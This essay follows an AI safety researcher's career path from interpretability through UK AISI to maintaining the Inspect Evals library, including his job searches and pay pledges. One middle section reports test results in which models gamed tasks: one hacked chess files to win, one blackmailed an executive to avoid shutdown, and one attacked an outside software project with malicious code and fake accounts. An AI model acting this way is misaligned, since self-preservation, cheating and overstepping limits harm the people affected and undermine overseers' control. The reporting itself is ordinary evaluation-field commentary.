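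The daily work of interpretability research felt like drudgery to Bailey, even though he thought the field's goal was a good one. No interpretability problem had ever properly "nerd-sniped" him, or gripped him so that he couldn't leave it alone. Nanda, by contrast, calls the field "an enormous nerd snipe" and thinks this is part of why it attracts too many people relative to other alignment work. When Bailey worked independently, he could try the obvious first technique or two from Nanda's demonstrations, but then found it hard to think of what to do next. He also had trouble reasoning backwards from the field's larger goal to a smaller one he could work on. He suspected he could have fixed most of these problems if the work had excited him.

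He gave no odds and did not mention any assessment from Nanda. He relied entirely on his own impressions, which is a weakness, though people usually judge what bores them more accurately than they judge their own ability.

He used "not suited" to mean that making him competitive in interpretability would take much more time and money than it would for other people who could do equally good work, and that this wasn't true of him in other parts of alignment. He didn't rule out becoming good enough to be worth funding, and thought he had a reasonable chance of eventually doing okay in interpretability with enough time, good mentoring and a proper organisation around him. He said he needed an organisation to finish work reliably when it didn't excite him, and he had just spent much of a year without one.

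Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the LTFF had moderately raised its bar for interpretability grants, because other funders and employers were now supporting the field and it wanted to encourage other kinds of safety research. Paying for a reluctant engineer to become an adequate interpretability researcher was therefore less valuable than it had been a year earlier. Bailey wrote that he might try interpretability anyway if it were the only way he could affect alignment. He was very glad that it wasn't, since evaluations work presented none of the difficulties he had with interpretability and he felt he could contribute immediately.

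## Returning to evaluations, finding a job and the years since

Towards the end of 2023, Bailey had to decide what to do after his interpretability project. He had left evaluations because he couldn't see who would act on a frightening result. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, he lists what had changed since then. GPT-4 had come out and drawn worldwide attention. AI companies had committed to red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out how it can go wrong. The British government had held the AI Safety Summit and promised £100 million for a taskforce on AI safety. He now found it much more plausible that a scary demonstration would get attention, or that test results would make the main companies slow down.

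In a forum comment from around this time, he said his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe had fallen from around 30% to around 25%, mainly because governments had begun taking AI seriously in a way he hadn't predicted. He had also become more worried about people misusing AI over the next five years and less worried about misaligned AI. He thought much of the benefit of government work would come from building a mature field of AI policy and evaluations before anyone urgently needed it.

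That argument is safer than the one about scary demonstrations, because it could hold even if no result in 2024 alarmed anybody, provided that the people and methods were ready when a later one did. Bailey makes a similar case on his website, where he says he wants to help build institutions that can test for capabilities that models may hide, such as deception, or that take a lot of work to bring out.

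### The job search

Bailey applied for several evaluations jobs, relying on his software engineering and his experience with language models. He got far in Apollo Research's hiring process, much further than with other jobs earlier in the year, but Apollo didn't hire him. He wasn't considering the British taskforce at first. He applied after hearing enough to think it was working on the right problems for the right reasons, and the hiring process strengthened that impression.

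This was a better way to choose than the one he had used for SERI MATS, when he applied to whoever might take him and compared the work afterwards. But some of his evidence came from the employer while it was recruiting him, when employers try to make a good impression.

Taking the job meant moving to London, giving up his apartment and getting rid of most of his things. He expected that after giving up so much, he would be tempted to rationalise the choice even if it turned out to be wrong. So he began to distinguish between his "job", what the taskforce had hired him to do, and his "mission", reducing existential risk. The two were correlated, or he wouldn't have taken the job, but he could do the job well and still fail at the mission.

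Under his new theory of change, the taskforce would test models and pass what it learned to policymakers, who would use it to improve British policy. Other countries would then copy that policy. He most feared that policymakers would ignore the findings. He planned to watch for this and look for a better path if it happened.

### Whether anyone acted

Australia is one test of that fear, and of his hope that other countries would follow Britain. In *AI Safety Forum*, a July 2026 speech, Andrew Charlton, then an assistant minister in the Australian government, used test results to explain why the country had set up its own AI Safety Institute. In one test, a leading model that was losing to a chess program hacked the files storing the positions of the pieces, forcing its opponent to resign. In another, a simulation, a model managing a company's email learned that an executive planned to shut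 it down and was having an affair, and it blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials. Bailey had once expected governments to ignore scary demonstrations like these.

However, the tests can't have given Australia the idea for an institute, because it had already committed to one under the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, before either result came out. In April 2025, The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* called Australia the only signatory that had yet to meet its commitments. At most, the results helped speed up an institute that was already overdue.

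The institute also has little power to act on what it finds. Charlton says it is not a regulator. *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI*, a journalist's newsletter about the institute's first head, says the institute "has no real powers" and that the government had dropped plans for an AI Act, mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses and an independent regulator. Charlton answers that existing regulators already understand their sectors and can apply rules faster, using the institute's evidence. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, replies that Australia needs more ambition.

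Other countries have copied Britain's testing more clearly than its policy. In May 2026 Australia signed agreements with Britain and Canada that give it access to their testing methods and expertise. In *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*, Ayres and Charlton present the British agreement as a way to cooperate on developing and governing AI.

In a second case, in Britain, a test itself went wrong. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In October AISI examined in a publication why the model had pursued this unsanctioned attack and drew broader lessons about model behaviour and oversight. The same month, it described how it had changed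 the security of its evaluations and set out the practices it thinks frontier AI companies most urgently need.

The institute took its own result seriously, but a model attacking an outsider during a government test is unusually hard to ignore, and a routine report might get less attention. The response was also largely an investigation, changes to the institute's own testing and advice to companies, which doesn't show whether British ministers listened. In Australia a minister clearly did listen, and that was the step Bailey worried about most. The weaker step in his theory seems to be the next one, where somebody with authority requires a company to act because of a test.

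### From UK AISI to Inspect Evals

Bailey spent about eighteen months at UK AISI. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding request, describes him as a founding member who worked as a research engineer on the Cyber & Autonomous Systems team. He was to start full time at Arcadia in mid-October 2025 as technical lead of Inspect Evals, and he later described himself as its head of technology and standards. By then he was working remotely from Australia.

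Inspect is a framework for running evaluations, and Inspect Evals is a public library of evaluations that use it. Researchers who invent an evaluation often publish rough code and then stop maintaining it. The library's maintainers and volunteers put these evaluations into a common form, so users can run any of them with a short command. By September 2025 the library had more than 90 evaluations, and its users included UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, and METR.

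The work is unglamorous, but faulty tests can mislead the policymakers Bailey wanted to inform. Users told Arcadia about evaluations that crashed and others that failed silently, for instance when a model got its score through a loophole and nobody noticed. Changes in other software could also silently alter how a test behaved. Bailey had been most useful to Joseph Bloom when he did the engineering Bloom kept putting off, and he was now doing similar work for a whole field.

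UK AISI paid for most of this, but the maintainers wanted more. They asked it to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff for September to November 2025, and the contract covered 1.2. Arcadia then asked donors for $50,000 to make up the difference. Marius Hobbhahn, whose organisation had turned Bailey down two years earlier, gave $10,000. Neel Nanda, whose stream Bailey had failed to get into, gave the last $20,000 and wrote that better open-source tools had "a clear theory of change". Both thought a larger funder should take over.

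Much of Bailey's own time went into getting AI agents to check the evaluations. He said that this had taken up the majority of one quarter. Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md* gives the agents' instructions. An agent that is repairing an evaluation goes through a checklist and rates how confident it is that it understands each item:

- With high confidence, it makes any change needed and ticks the item.
- With medium confidence, it does its best and writes down its questions.
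- With low confidence, it writes down the problem and leaves the item alone.

When an agent is only reviewing, it makes no changes. It records each standard the evaluation fails to meet, where the fault is and how to fix it, then drafts a polite comment that begins with "(Agent)". Another workflow searches the logs of past test runs for misleading results, such as a model succeeding by exploiting a loophole, or failing because of a network fault or because it put a correct answer in the wrong format. The maintainers can then judge how much of a score reflects what the model can do.

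Under Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist*, a human maintainer still reviewed the code after the agents and had to approve it before a new evaluation was added. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* says coding agents currently work best in "centaur" mode, with a human and an AI working as a team. It requires a person to review and test any code an agent writes, and asks contributors to answer human reviewers in their own words.

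Even with agents, the maintainers couldn't keep up with the library's growth. It had passed 120 evaluations by 8 May 2026, when it stopped accepting code for new ones. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that checking every submission thoroughly had created unreasonable friction, and that evaluations in a single package kept needing incompatible versions of other software. Authors now keep their code in their own repositories and list their evaluations in a register. Most quality checks no longer block a listing, so users have to judge whether an evaluation is good enough.

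The library also has a new maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November, lists Generality Labs, a London non-profit, as the maintainer and Arcadia as an early contributor. Bailey had earlier mentioned that his team was restructuring.

### Giving away the extra pay

While applying for jobs again, Bailey considered joining the safety team at Google DeepMind. In *Jay Bailey's Shortform*, he says he worried that the incentives at a frontier company would affect his judgment, since most people who join such a company probably think they are immune. He therefore promised himself and several people close to him that he would donate everything such a job paid above what he would have earned elsewhere. He almost immediately felt much less interested in the job. He had assumed that pay wasn't influencing him, because he didn't yet have an offer,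 already had enough money and lived well below his means. He now thinks anyone who considers joining a frontier company to reduce extinction risk should make the same promise, and he has invited people to ask him about his own if he ever joins one.

He told a reader that taking the job could make things worse in three ways. The company might use his work mainly to make AI more capable. He might improve its reputation, or work on smaller risks, when he could have done something more useful elsewhere. Or he might gradually come to believe that alignment was easy, which would lead to one of the first two outcomes.

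A reader on the EA Forum objected that some people should want a higher income, because they can put the money to good use. Bailey agreed in general but said frontier companies were a special case. He compared joining one to leaving an animal advocacy group to lobby from inside a meat producer for three times the pay. The move might be best for animals, he argued, but anyone who stands to gain so much from it should distrust their own reasoning.

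Another reader pointed out that donations could also be a reason to take the company job, if the two jobs were otherwise about equally useful and the extra salary would rescue a good project that nobody else would fund. In a separate discussion of such pledges, one commenter argued that someone who gives to causes they believe in still has a reason to keep earning, and that only wasting the money would remove it. Bailey partly answered this argument in his comment about the three risks, where he said that the good his donations could do was abstract and didn't move him emotionally as a large salary did. The promise seems useful for someone like that. It would help less with a person who gets real satisfaction from giving, and it wouldn't reduce the appeal of status, which Bailey also lists among the things that draw people to these companies.

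Bailey wrote that he would very likely join Australia's new institute instead, and was only waiting for a security clearance. Before the institute opened, experts had warned that too much red tape could put off the best candidates, according to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026). It is unclear whether Bailey joined. The institute's *About us* page lists no staff, and Charlton says only that the team includes people who have worked at UK AISI and Google DeepMind. Bailey could be one of them, but his EA Forum profile lists Arcadia as his employer.

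### When to give up

Bailey's loose rule was to leave the field if he couldn't get a job in it and failed twice to get funding. He never came close to meeting it, because the LTFF approved both grants he describes. But at the fund's 37.4% acceptance rate, an applicant with average chances would fail twice about 39% of the time if the two decisions were independent. The real figure is probably higher, since the reasons for the first rejection may also apply to the second.

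The other half of the rule is vaguer because Bailey gave no number of job applications and no date, so a person could keep coming close to being hired for years.

He stated the rule in reply to a commenter who had thanked him for his honesty. The commenter said that without such accounts, survivorship bias distorts readers' picture, because they see the published papers and not the failed experiments. Bailey agreed, and said this was his main reason for writing. He wanted readers whose plans had gone wrong to be able to tell themselves that things hadn't yet gone worse for them than for him, "so we're still probably okay".

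That reassurance is also subject to survivorship bias, because Bailey had a job when he wrote it. Readers who are doing as badly as he once was learn from it that recovery is possible, but not how many people in their position recovered. To know that, they would also need to hear from people who gave up, who have less reason to write.

A software developer in Canada with a philosophy degree from Oxford did write. In early 2023, burnt out from coding, the developer decided to help machine learning researchers and policymakers understand each other, and took a master's degree in international affairs with scholarship money. The developer completed the fast.ai course, wrote a thesis on how states can prepare for AI crises, sent a senior official regular summaries of safety research and did a government internship. The developer then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology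 policy, and to every organisation connected with the International AI Safety Report that had openings. The developer got no interviews and stopped trying a year after the internship ended.

This developer had done much of what Bailey recommends. The plan had a theory of change and used a real comparative advantage, since hardly anyone else on the course understood how neural networks learn. But it depended on employers seeing that they needed a translator, and the developer later admitted to having thought too little about how hard it would be to convince them. An unusual skill helps in a job search only if someone is hiring for it, and organisations were already advertising jobs that suited Bailey's engineering skills.

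The developer had plenty of encouragement, including from officials who said such a candidate sounded "super-qualified". Interviews would have been much better evidence. Bailey could see he was getting further with Apollo than with earlier employers, even though Apollo also rejected him.

Rejection late in a hiring process is weaker evidence about a candidate than early rejection. In a recent set of interviews, 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. One went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance. If 20 equally good candidates compete for one place, each has a 5% chance, and someone who got that far 20 times would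 still have about a 36% chance of getting no offer. Many of the interviewees had come forward after reading an earlier article about problems in hiring, so they may have been unusually frustrated. They said that employers rarely explained rejections, which makes it hard to tell bad luck from a missing skill.

Bailey's rule doesn't account for money, which also matters. A commenter on Heramb Podar's *Quick takes* argued that hiring was hard but that many technical people risked little, because what they learned would be useful elsewhere in the industry. They also wanted people to be slower to recommend the field to anyone who might face financial hardship. Bailey had a grant to live on and could have gone back to software. Someone without either should probably choose a date or a minimum amount of savings before starting.

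Matt Fisher, a software engineer in Melbourne with 20 years' experience, entered the field more gradually. He began contributing to Arcadia's evaluations work as a volunteer in July 2024 and became its main senior engineer, on contract, in January 2025. Another engineer on the team kept a job at an Australian bank while working on Inspect Evals for 15 to 20 hours a week. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes a programme in which each volunteer spent a week getting started and then wrote a plan, which a manager and another volunteer reviewed before coding began.

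That route has since narrowed, because Inspect Evals accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. A newcomer can still build an evaluation in the evenings, publish it and list it in the register, and so find out whether they like the work before giving up a salary.
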